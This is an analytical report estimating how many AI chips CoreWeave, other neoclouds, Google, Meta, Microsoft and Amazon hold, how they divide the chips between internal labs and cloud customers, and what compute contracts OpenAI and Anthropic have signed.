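Abilene has quadrupled since the end of 2025, but Oracle's whole fleet has probably grown more slowly. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the nine months to October 2026 was roughly $270 billion. If Oracle still accounted for 7.5% of that and paid $50,000 per GPU, it bought about 400,000 GPUs, or 1 million H100e. That would bring its fleet to about 2 million H100e and raise Abilene's share from a quarter to half. If the fleet had quadrupled too, it would total about 4 million H100e.

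## How many GPUs do CoreWeave and the other neoclouds hold?

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100e. Its power figures suggest it had roughly 890,000 running by the end of September 2026. Microsoft already owned several times as much compute as CoreWeave, but it also provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, which means it was using much of CoreWeave's fleet. The other neoclouds are much smaller, and few publish how many GPUs they have running.

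### Borrowing against contracts

A neocloud usually finds a customer before it buys the chips. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes contracts averaging about five years, under which customers pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it ("take-or-pay"). CoreWeave borrows against such a contract and the equipment, buys Nvidia GPUs, installs them in leased data centers, and repays the loan from the customer's payments.

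The sums are tight but can work. At $3 an hour and 80% utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave's Blackwell chips, one GPU earns:

$3 × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ $21,000 a year

A GB200 costs up to $50,000 with networking, so rent covers the purchase in about two and a half years, not counting interest, electricity and the building lease. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% interest on its debt. On $50,000, that is about $4,000 a year, or a fifth of the GPU's rental income.

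CoreWeave's debt rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $46.9 billion nine months later. The later figure is about $53,000 for each GPU in operation, although some of the debt paid for chips that weren't running yet. Interest cost the company $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, four times its operating income (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

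Lenders trust CoreWeave's customer contracts much more than they trust the company itself. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that some of its bonds have recently yielded more than 16%. Dina cites early talks about a yield of 7% to 7.5% on a planned loan tied to customer contracts. Customers are also becoming a source of financing, as CoreWeave expects them to provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

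Nvidia invests in neoclouds so that it depends less on the hyperscalers. Nvidia also rents neocloud capacity for some of its own research, according to Epoch AI, so it can be a neocloud's supplier, shareholder and customer at once. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027. Orders that Nvidia helps to pay for are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a hyperscaler spending its own cash.

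### CoreWeave's count, from megawatts to GPUs

CoreWeave published both its GPU count and its power when it prepared to list its shares in March 2025. It had 53,000 GPUs on 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 on 360 megawatts a year later:

(360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) ≈ 1,472 W per added GPU

The result also suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power, which excludes cooling. Epoch AI separately calculates that an H100 needs 1,454 watts of IT power, within about 1% of CoreWeave's figure. If CoreWeave's megawatts included cooling, the figure should have been at least 1,600 watts.

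Almost all the GPUs added in 2023 and 2024 were Hoppers. The 17,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had at the end of 2022 used only 588 watts each, which suggests they were a mix of older and smaller chips. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of them in 2023 and leaves the rest out of its model because they would add almost nothing to today's total.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which was 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts at the ends of the four quarters. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought Hoppers and Blackwells in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that it installed them between five weeks and three months after Nvidia recorded the sale. Blackwells need about 2,080 to 2,260 watts each, so the 490 megawatts CoreWeave added that year could power about 247,000 Hoppers and Blackwells combined.

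If CoreWeave had kept buying only H100s, the same power would have supported about 333,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The mix of GPUs it actually bought provided about 530,000 H100e with fewer chips. Together with the earlier fleet, these bring the total to 497,000 GPUs and 781,000 H100e.

The published 90% interval, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, looks too narrow. It accounts for uncertainty about Nvidia's sales mix but assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix. The total would be about 713,000 H100e if half of the new power had gone to Hoppers, and about 845,000 if all of it had gone to GB200s. The higher end is more plausible, because CoreWeave was among the first clouds to offer each new version of Blackwell.

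CoreWeave also owned chips that were waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that it would add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, and that it had already bought the GPUs for about 40% of that. The methodology puts this inventory at 79,000 GPUs, which doesn't fit its own total of 520,000:

520,000 − 497,000 = 23,000 GPUs in inventory

The 79,000 figure is probably the number of GPUs needed for the whole quarter. Forty percent of that is about 32,000, which is much closer to the 23,000 in the total. The published figure for owned compute, 852,000 H100e, may be slightly high for a similar reason. If the 23,000 GPUs were all Blackwells, CoreWeave would have owned about 839,000 H100e, which is also the midpoint of Epoch AI's interval.

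### Two cross-checks

The estimate implies that CoreWeave would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025 if Hoppers rented for $2 an hour, Blackwells for $3, and customers paid for 80% of the available hours. Its actual revenue was $5.13 billion, according to CoreWeave (2026).

This is a close match, but it depends heavily on the assumed prices. The 250,000 GPUs from before 2025 account for about $3.5 billion of the predicted revenue. At $1.30 an hour, the H100 price in SemiAnalysis's August 2025 surveys, they would have earned about $2.3 billion, and the prediction would fall to $3.7 billion. CoreWeave signed many of its contracts when H100s were scarcer, so $2 an hour is reasonable for its older chips. But because changing this one price can move the prediction by about a quarter, the match can't confirm the chip count to within a few percent.

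Epoch AI also compared CoreWeave with OpenAI's data center in Abilene, which it then thought had 864 H100e per megawatt:

850 MW × 864 ≈ 734,000 H100e

That is only 6% below the main estimate, but the closeness seems coincidental. Applying Abilene's revised ratio of about 1,235 H100e per megawatt to all 850 megawatts gives over a million H100e. This is too many, because more than 40% of CoreWeave's power was running Hoppers installed before 2025.

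A fairer comparison applies Abilene's ratio only to the power that CoreWeave added in 2025:

250,000 + 490 MW × 1,235 ≈ 855,000 H100e

This result is best treated as an upper limit because some of the GPUs added in 2025 were Hoppers. The main estimate is 9% lower, about as expected.

### Growth in 2026

CoreWeave's active power doubled in the first nine months of 2026. The Energy Mag reports that it added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter to reach 1.5 gigawatts, so it must have had about 1 gigawatt at the end of March. Global Data Center Hub reports over 1.7 gigawatts in September. The table converts the new power at 2,170 watts and 2.53 H100e per GPU, which assumes that all the new chips were Blackwells.

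| Date | Active power | GPUs in operation | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 (disclosed) | about 250,000 |
| End of 2025 | 850 MW | 497,000 (Epoch AI) | 781,000 |
| March 2026 | about 1,000 MW | about 570,000 | about 960,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,500 MW | about 800,000 | about 1.5 million |
| September 2026 | over 1,700 MW | about 890,000 | about 1.8 million |
| End of 2026 (guidance) | over 1,850 MW | about 960,000 | about 1.9 million |

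By this estimate, CoreWeave's running fleet in September was about as large as xAI's in late November.

The calculation assumes that CoreWeave retired no chips. CoreWeave's managers said that its older Ampere and Hopper GPUs rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second, so it had little reason to retire them. The conversion leaves out Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which CoreWeave has also started running.

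CoreWeave's revenue suggests that the estimate isn't too low. With Epoch AI's figures for prices and utilisation, an average of 845,000 GPUs would have brought in about $4.0 billion in the third quarter, while CoreWeave reported $3.66 billion. The difference could be because CoreWeave is growing fast and new chips bring in no revenue until the customer accepts them.

CoreWeave probably owned well over 890,000 GPUs in September. It spent $14.5 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, partly because it brought deliveries forward. If 60% of that went on GPUs and networking at $50,000 per GPU, it bought about 174,000 GPUs, but the 200 megawatts it switched on were enough for only about 92,000. The true share is unknown, and Rubin systems may cost more per chip. Still, Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave buys its chips about five weeks before it needs them may no longer hold.

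CoreWeave had contracts for much more data-center power than its GPUs used. The contracts totaled over 4.6 gigawatts in September 2026. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025) put the total a year earlier at 2.9 gigawatts. About 2.9 of the 4.6 gigawatts were not yet running, and CoreWeave had probably not bought most of the GPUs for that capacity.

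### The other neoclouds

Few other neoclouds' GPUs can be counted in the same way. The GPU figures in the table come from Air Street Press, as of 1 July 2026.

| Firm | Figure | Status | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park (US) | 24,000 Hopper GPUs | operating | about 24,000 |
| E2E Networks (India) | 1,024 Blackwell GPUs | operating | about 2,600 |
| IREN (Australia) | 50,000 B300s | ordered | about 127,000 |
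| Nscale (UK) | 200,000 GB300s for Microsoft | committed | about 506,000 |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | $3 billion, five-year contract with Meta | contracted in 2025 | about 50,000 |
| Lambda (US) | no count | – | – |
| Crusoe (US) | no count of its own chips | – | – |
| Fluidstack (UK) | no count; developing a site with Anthropic | planned | – |

The Nebius figure is calculated from the value of the contract, assuming $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price that Epoch AI uses for Meta's rentals. It covers only one customer, so Nebius's whole fleet could be much larger.

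The two operating fleets in the table total about 27,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the 3.2 million that unlisted owners held at the end of 2025. The orders and commitments are more than twenty times as large. Telecom and internet companies have also built clouds, but those with published counts are small. Deutsche Telekom's Blackwell cluster in Munich has 10,000 GPUs, and SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea have 4,000 each.

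Crusoe's holdings are easy to overestimate because it builds large sites for other firms. Crediting it with Oracle's 1.02 million H100e at Abilene would make it look larger than CoreWeave was at the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not easily find out how many chips Crusoe owns. Fluidstack's holdings are also easy to overestimate, because it may never own most of the TPUs at the site it is developing with Anthropic.

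For Nebius and Lambda, Epoch AI says only that their revenue is a small fraction of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to compute and was true at the end of 2025, those 15 firms held less than 852,000 H100e, or under 57,000 each on average.

That limit is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's suggestion that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute without a named owner. This compute totals 3.2 million H100e, so neoclouds would have to own at least 1.6 million. Even if the next 15 firms held 850,000 of that, another 750,000 would have to belong to smaller neoclouds or to firms in Asia and the Middle East. This is possible, since there are dozens of neoclouds. But the outside estimate may have compared revenue or power rather than compute, and businesses and public bodies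 may own more of the 3.2 million than Epoch AI thinks.

### The same chips in several totals

Suppose CoreWeave buys a GPU and rents it to Microsoft, which uses it to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave counts the GPU's power in its active capacity, Microsoft can count it in its cloud capacity, and OpenAI can count it in the gigawatts it reports. All three figures can be correct, but adding them counts the same GPU three times.

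With CoreWeave, the overlap is large. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and about 67% in 2025, according to the company's filing as quoted in *Primary documents*. If Microsoft had the same share of the running chips at the end of 2025:

67% × 781,000 ≈ 520,000 H100e

This equals 15% of all the compute Microsoft owned. The true overlap was probably smaller, because annual revenue reflects rentals throughout 2025, and other customers took much of the capacity that opened late in the year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers together provided 65% of revenue. If Microsoft was using half of the fleet by the end of 2025, the overlap was about 390,000 H100e.

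Epoch AI's ownership figures are meant to avoid double counting, but the analysts' estimates behind them could still introduce it. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs in 2024. If it rented 62% of them to Microsoft, that would be about 122,000, or a quarter as many as the 485,000 Hoppers that Omdia estimates Microsoft bought that year. If Omdia's figure includes GPUs that Microsoft rented, Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft is too high.

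### Do neoclouds spread out control of compute?

Neoclouds make ownership of compute less concentrated, but a five-year take-or-pay contract gives most of the control to the customer. CoreWeave can't take GPUs away from Microsoft and rent them to a startup that offers more money, whereas SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Microsoft probably rented 390,000 to 520,000 H100e from CoreWeave. Counting these with the hyperscalers' own chips raises the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute from 71% to 73% or 74%. CoreWeave's other customers share the rest of its compute, which is between 1% and 2% of the world's total.

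CoreWeave's customer base is broadening. Its largest customer accounted for 85% of contracted future revenue at the start of 2025 and no more than 35% by the end of the year. CoreWeave also reports that the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew by about 150%, and that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. A developer such as Mistral or Midjourney can rent from a neocloud instead of a hyperscaler that sells competing models.

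Most new spending on neoclouds comes from a few very large companies. Meta and OpenAI have signed contracts worth billions of dollars with CoreWeave, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic became a customer in 2026. Microsoft is the customer for Nscale's 200,000 GPUs, the largest commitment in the table. Several hyperscalers are both customers and competitors of CoreWeave, so they could let their contracts lapse once they have built enough capacity of their own. CoreWeave would then have to find new customers for hundreds of thousands of ageing GPUs while still repaying the loans it took out to buy newer ones.

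Neoclouds also use a narrower range of chips than hyperscalers. CoreWeave and the other neoclouds with published counts rely almost entirely on Nvidia, and Fluidstack's TPU project is the main exception. If Nvidia raised its prices or sold its newest chips to other customers, Google could install more TPUs, but CoreWeave would have few alternatives.

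## How do the owners divide their chips between their own AI and cloud customers?

Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably uses a little under half of the total, partly through the cloud business. Meta has no cloud division and seems to split its chips about evenly between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and ads. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used 30% to 50% of the chips Microsoft was running, and Anthropic probably used about a third of Amazon's. Google's cloud share is the only one of these figures disclosed by an owner.

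### Three uses that overlap

A hyperscaler can rent its chips to customers, give them to its own AI lab, or use them to run AI inside existing products such as search, advertising and office software. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear which of these uses takes the most chips.

The categories also overlap. When a business pays to use Google's Gemini models through Google Cloud, the chips serve a cloud customer but run a DeepMind model. Google also uses Gemini to match advertisements to search queries, and it improved that matching almost monthly for two years, according to the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That compute could count towards either the lab or the advertising business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes its figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab as especially uncertain.

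Chips that cloud companies use to sell outside developers' models are also hard to classify as internal or customer use. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Anthropic pays for the chips used in these sales and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's compute. OpenAI doesn't pay for the chips that Microsoft uses to sell its models, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Including or excluding these chips can change either developer's total by 10% to 25%.

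### What Google's "half" means

In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to its cloud business that year. She repeated the figure at a conference a month later, according to Alphabet's transcript (2026). She had put the 2025 share at around half, according to a press report cited by Epoch AI.

Ashkenazi didn't say whether she was dividing up chips, electrical power or money. The difference matters because Google pays much more for a given amount of compute from Nvidia than from its own TPUs. On the estimates in earlier sections, Google spent about $27 billion with Nvidia in 2024 and 2025 and about $19 billion on TPUs, yet Nvidia chips make up only a quarter of its compute. If she was dividing up money, and nearly all the Nvidia chips went to Cloud, Cloud's half could be as little as a quarter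 of the compute. That is an extreme case, since Google rents many TPUs to Anthropic. But Ashkenazi said that Google uses mostly TPUs internally, so a split by money would probably overstate Cloud's share of the compute.

She may also have meant only new capacity, since she gave the February figure in answer to a question about capital spending. This matters less, because Google acquired nearly three quarters of its end-2025 fleet during that year. If Cloud got half of those new chips, its share of the whole fleet would be between 43% and 57%, as long as it had between a quarter and three quarters of the older chips.

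### The DeepMind estimate

Epoch AI starts from the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 and removes those not yet running. It then estimates what part of each half DeepMind used, including the chips that run Gemini for users:

half × 35% of Cloud + half × 57% of the rest = 46%

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 running × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.01 to 2.55 million. The last column of the table shows how DeepMind's total changes when one input varies across its interval and the others stay at their medians.

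| Input | Median | 90% interval | Basis | DeepMind total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Google owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | estimated from chip sales | 1.35–1.86 million |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | assumed deployment lag | 1.26–2.02 million |
| Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Google's statement | 1.54–1.62 million |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud | 35% | 20–61% | largely a guess | 1.32–2.03 million |
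| DeepMind's share of the rest | 57% | 40–81% | largely a guess | 1.29–1.99 million |

The one input Google has disclosed hardly affects the estimate, because DeepMind uses part of both halves. The delay in deploying chips affects the estimate about as much as either guess does.

The 35% looks a little high. It implies that about 600,000 H100e were running Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI argues that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 1 million, because Google ranked behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the business market and Anthropic was probably using less than 1 million to run all its models. The same reasoning supports a limit below 600,000. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e in total, and most of its 2025 compute spending went on research and training, so it probably had less than 600,000 for running models. But if Google charged less for its models, it could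 have used more compute than Anthropic while earning less revenue.

The 57%, by contrast, may be too low. Alphabet reports a group of costs called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. By the end of the year it was running at $17 billion to $22 billion annually. OpenAI spent about 42% of its research and development budget on compute that year. If Alphabet spent the same fraction, and a TPU costs Google about $1 per H100e-hour to own and run:

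$17.5 billion × 42% ÷ (8,760 hours × $1) ≈ 840,000 H100e

That would be about half of the compute outside Cloud. If the overall share were 57%, only about 140,000 H100e would be left for the Gemini app, which had more than 750 million monthly users, and for the AI answers in Google Search. The calculation is rough because the $17.5 billion includes some legal and charitable costs and Alphabet doesn't publish the fraction it spends on chips. But if one guess is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel in the total.

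SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. If half of the compute goes to Cloud, training would fill 80% of the other half. That would leave only a fifth of that half for the Gemini app, AI in Search, the advertising systems and YouTube's recommendations, which seems too little. Epoch AI notes the conflict without resolving it. Both figures could be right if Ashkenazi's split was by money rather than by compute. With Cloud at a quarter of the compute, training would take just over half of the rest.

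If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepMind probably used more than 1.58 million H100e. If training takes 40% of the running fleet and Gemini for business customers takes 35% of Cloud's share, which is Epoch's figure, together they use 57.5% of the fleet, or about 2 million H100e, before counting consumer products. That total is well inside the published interval but above its median.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (90% interval 214,000 to 775,000). Google gave no split for that year, so Epoch assumed that DeepMind's share was between 25% and 75%. The nearly fourfold rise in 2025 therefore comes mostly from the growth of Google's fleet and isn't evidence that DeepMind's share changed.

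### Google's research comes first

Google doesn't have enough compute for all of its uses. Ashkenazi said in March 2026 that Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply. MarketBeat reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met the demand.

Pichai said in an October interview that DeepMind's research gets compute first and Google plans its other businesses around that, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He described the choice as "forgoing short-term revenues" and said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a fuller account of the interview by 龙, adds that he called having enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable.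 He gave no figures for how much compute research receives or how much revenue Cloud loses.

Google can meet DeepMind's needs first and still have half of its compute left for Cloud, so DeepMind's priority doesn't necessarily give it the largest share. Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). But some of that revenue comes from sales of TPU systems and from ordinary cloud services, so it is weak evidence of how Google divides the chips it keeps.

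The split can also change within a year. Ashkenazi said Google tracks the return on each use of compute and reallocates when demand shifts. Because most internal work runs on TPUs, Google can move capacity between teams fairly easily. The total is harder to change, since Google's compute today reflects decisions Pichai made in 2024.

### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

The same method gives Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025:

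2.31 million H100e owned × 0.74 running × 52% ≈ 890,000 H100e

890,000 + 91,000 rented ≈ 980,000 H100e

Epoch AI publishes a slightly higher median of 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. The medians differ because the medians of simulated inputs don't add up exactly to the median of the total. For simplicity, Epoch assigns all the rented compute to the lab. It also assumes that Meta uses most of its other chips for recommendations.

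Meta hasn't disclosed the 52%, and the interval for it is wide, from 33% to 81%. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommendations, and not to generative AI. But core business also covers spending that has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the spending is on AI and core business takes 51% of the total. All the non-AI spending belongs to core business, so recommendations get:

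51% − 30% = 21% of all capital spending

21 ÷ 70 = 30% of AI spending

The lab would then get 70% of the AI spending, even though the core business got most of the money overall. So Meta's statement shows that recommendations still received a lot of new compute, but not necessarily more than the lab.

Outside estimates are closer to an even split. In mid-2025, analysts said on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs were used for recommendations. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. Two thirds of the compute Meta was running at the end of 2025 had been added that year. If half of that new compute went to the lab, and the lab had between 25% and 81% of the older chips, its overall share would be between 42% and 60%.

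Meta's known training sites suggest a minimum for the lab's share. If the lab had all of Prometheus, where Meta trained its Muse models, and kept the cluster of 129,000 H100s, the two sites gave it about 548,000 H100e in January 2026. That was 32% of Meta's running compute, almost exactly the bottom of Epoch's interval. The lab probably had other chips too, for research and for running its models, so a share near 32% would be surprising. The minimum isn't certain, though, because Meta hasn't said that the lab had either site to itself.

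Meta is also likely to limit how far it favours the lab. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of the recent growth in time spent on its apps, including a 30% rise for videos on Instagram (Epoch AI cites the figure from an earnings call). Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" in 2025, but moving most chips away from recommendations would put much larger revenues at risk.

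A share of about half is therefore a reasonable estimate, and 40% to 60% fits the evidence best. Epoch AI assumes 45% for the end of 2024, which gives 248,000 H100e.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

Oracle mainly rents its AI chips to cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon also have large clouds, but they have AI labs and many products that use AI as well. Epoch AI presumes that these labs use much less compute than DeepMind or Meta's lab, because their models appear less advanced. It is not confident about this, since either lab could have a lot of compute given the size of its parent company.

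The largest tenants are easier to estimate. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle's Abilene site supplied about 255,000 of that, and OpenAI's probable 20% share of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 suggests another 156,000 or so:

1.74 million − 255,000 − 156,000 ≈ 1.33 million H100e from Microsoft

Microsoft rents an estimated 390,000 to 520,000 H100e from CoreWeave. If it passed all of that on to OpenAI, about 800,000 to 900,000 H100e of Microsoft's own chips would have been serving OpenAI, or 1.33 million if it passed on none. Assuming that three quarters of Microsoft's 3.5 million H100e were running, OpenAI was using roughly 30% to 50% of the running capacity. The share would be lower if OpenAI also had Oracle capacity outside Abilene.

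This doesn't include the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks they could amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute, or 435,000 H100e, about a sixth of what Microsoft was running. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from these sales but has received nothing since the companies renegotiated in April 2026, so this compute now looks much more like part of Microsoft's own business.

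Anthropic was probably using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips at the end of 2025. The New Carlisle site accounts for 470,000 of this. The upper figure includes around 200,000 at a site in Mississippi, which at least one analyst says Amazon also built for Anthropic. If three quarters of Amazon's chips were running, Anthropic was using between 26% and 37% of them, not counting the Nvidia GPUs it also rents from Amazon.

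Less is known about how these companies ration what remains. Amazon's Andy Jassy is widely quoted as saying that cloud compute is sold out until 2028, but this is hearsay that the investor Ben Horowitz passed on in a podcast. Even if Jassy said it, the remark would not show how much compute Amazon keeps for itself.

Prices are better evidence that capacity is scarce. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. When these two largest customers expand, smaller cloud customers pay more, even if Microsoft and Amazon don't deliberately limit their access.

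### How much of the world's compute do frontier developers use?

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that the developers who started the AI boom use only a minority of the world's AI compute. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the compute running at the end of 2025. With DeepMind and Meta's lab included, the total was probably still under half.

Epoch has since refined its estimates for all five, so the claim can be tested against different deployment lags. A longer lag raises the share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose estimates are mostly based on running capacity, but lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which are based on purchases.

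| Deployment lag | World compute running, H100e | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | All five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 17.4 million | 20% | 39% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 22% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 30% | 47% |

The five stay below half in every case. The claim about the first three is a little less certain. If each were at the top of its 90% interval, together they would have 4.7 million H100e, or 29% of the world total if chips take one quarter to install and 39% if they take two. It's unlikely that all three estimates are that far off, or that the whole industry took six months to install its chips. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would add at most 5 percentage points.

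Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of how the other half was used. Recommendation systems at Meta and Google probably account for a large part of it. Other likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and teams working on images, video, biology and robotics.

The minority is growing, however. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026, while the world's stock has lately grown between 2.6-fold and threefold a year. xAI keeps probably no more than about 1 million H100e for itself, now that it rents out so much of its capacity. Starting from 16 million H100e running worldwide, that gives for the end of 2026:

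(1.74 million + 1.19 million) × 4 + 1 million ≈ 12.7 million H100e

12.7 million ÷ 42–48 million ≈ 26% to 31%

The three developers' combined share of the running compute would then have risen from 22% to roughly 30% in a year. The chips that Anthropic rents from xAI don't affect this total, because both companies are among the three.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. In practice they would probably struggle to keep up that pace sooner, because long-term contracts already tie up much of the remaining compute. Once they used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did too. Epoch calculates that annual spending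 on AI chips and data centers, already close to $1 trillion, would then have to more than double every year.

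## What compute have OpenAI and Anthropic contracted for?

OpenAI has signed contracts worth about $730 billion for AI computing, and Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing and the infrastructure for it. Both totals cover many years and include a lot of capacity that does not exist yet. In 2025 the two companies together spent about $23 billion on cloud compute. Anthropic can probably pay the bills due over the next year, while OpenAI's plans depend more on money it has yet to raise or earn.

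### What the two companies were using

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these into chips much as it does for CoreWeave, using Nvidia's recent sales mix for each year's new power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results as 103,000 H100e for 2023, about 385,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). Power tripled each year, but compute grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt:

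2024: 282,000 H100e ÷ 400 MW added ≈ 700 H100e per MW

2025: 1.36 million H100e ÷ 1,300 MW added ≈ 1,040 H100e per MW

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. As a separate check on its power-based figures, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year and divides it by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the power-based figure. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 385,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI disclosed them for those dates.

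For Anthropic at the end of 2025, Epoch AI starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors and allows a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. With Trainium2 chips drawing about half of the power, the average is 865 H100e per megawatt:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. The estimate depends less on the assumed mix of chips than on the memo. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

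Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, yet the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the gap, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and differences in accounting.

Later accounts make the first explanation look sufficient. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, or about $22 billion a year. If spending rose smoothly from its 2025 level to that rate, it was running at about $13 billion a year when 2025 ended. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for Meta's long contracts:

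$13 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.34) ≈ 1.1 million H100e

The memo's 1.4 gigawatts no longer looks too high, although the price is an assumption and the two spending figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

### OpenAI's deals of 2025

OpenAI announced or signed at least seven large deals in 2025. It has no public filing of its own, and most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a tracker of compute contracts. The deal sizes and periods below come from company announcements or press reports at the time.

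| Supplier | Size | Period | Binding? | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (Stargate) | 4.5 GW, about $300 billion | about five years from 2027 | contract, exit terms unpublished | Oracle says it has the funding; OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene |
| Nvidia | at least 10 GW, with up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia | first GW in late 2026 | no, letter of intent | became a $30 billion equity stake |
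| AMD | 6 GW | first GW in late 2026 | signed, price unpublished | one cloud contract for 457 MW of AMD chips |
| Broadcom | 10 GW of OpenAI's own chip | late 2026 to 2029 | term sheet | first silicon delivered by June |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | no end date published | contract, exit terms unpublished | still counted in full |
| Amazon | $38 billion | seven years | contract, exit terms unpublished | now about $138 billion, with 2 GW of Trainium from 2027 |
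| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | about five years | probably take-or-pay | OpenAI probably provided 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 |

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI in November 2026. It credits Amazon with $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and taking away Anthropic's $110 billion minimum gives the $138 billion in the table. The four deals with prices then make up nearly all of OpenAI's total:

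$300 billion + $250 billion + $138 billion + $22 billion ≈ $710 billion

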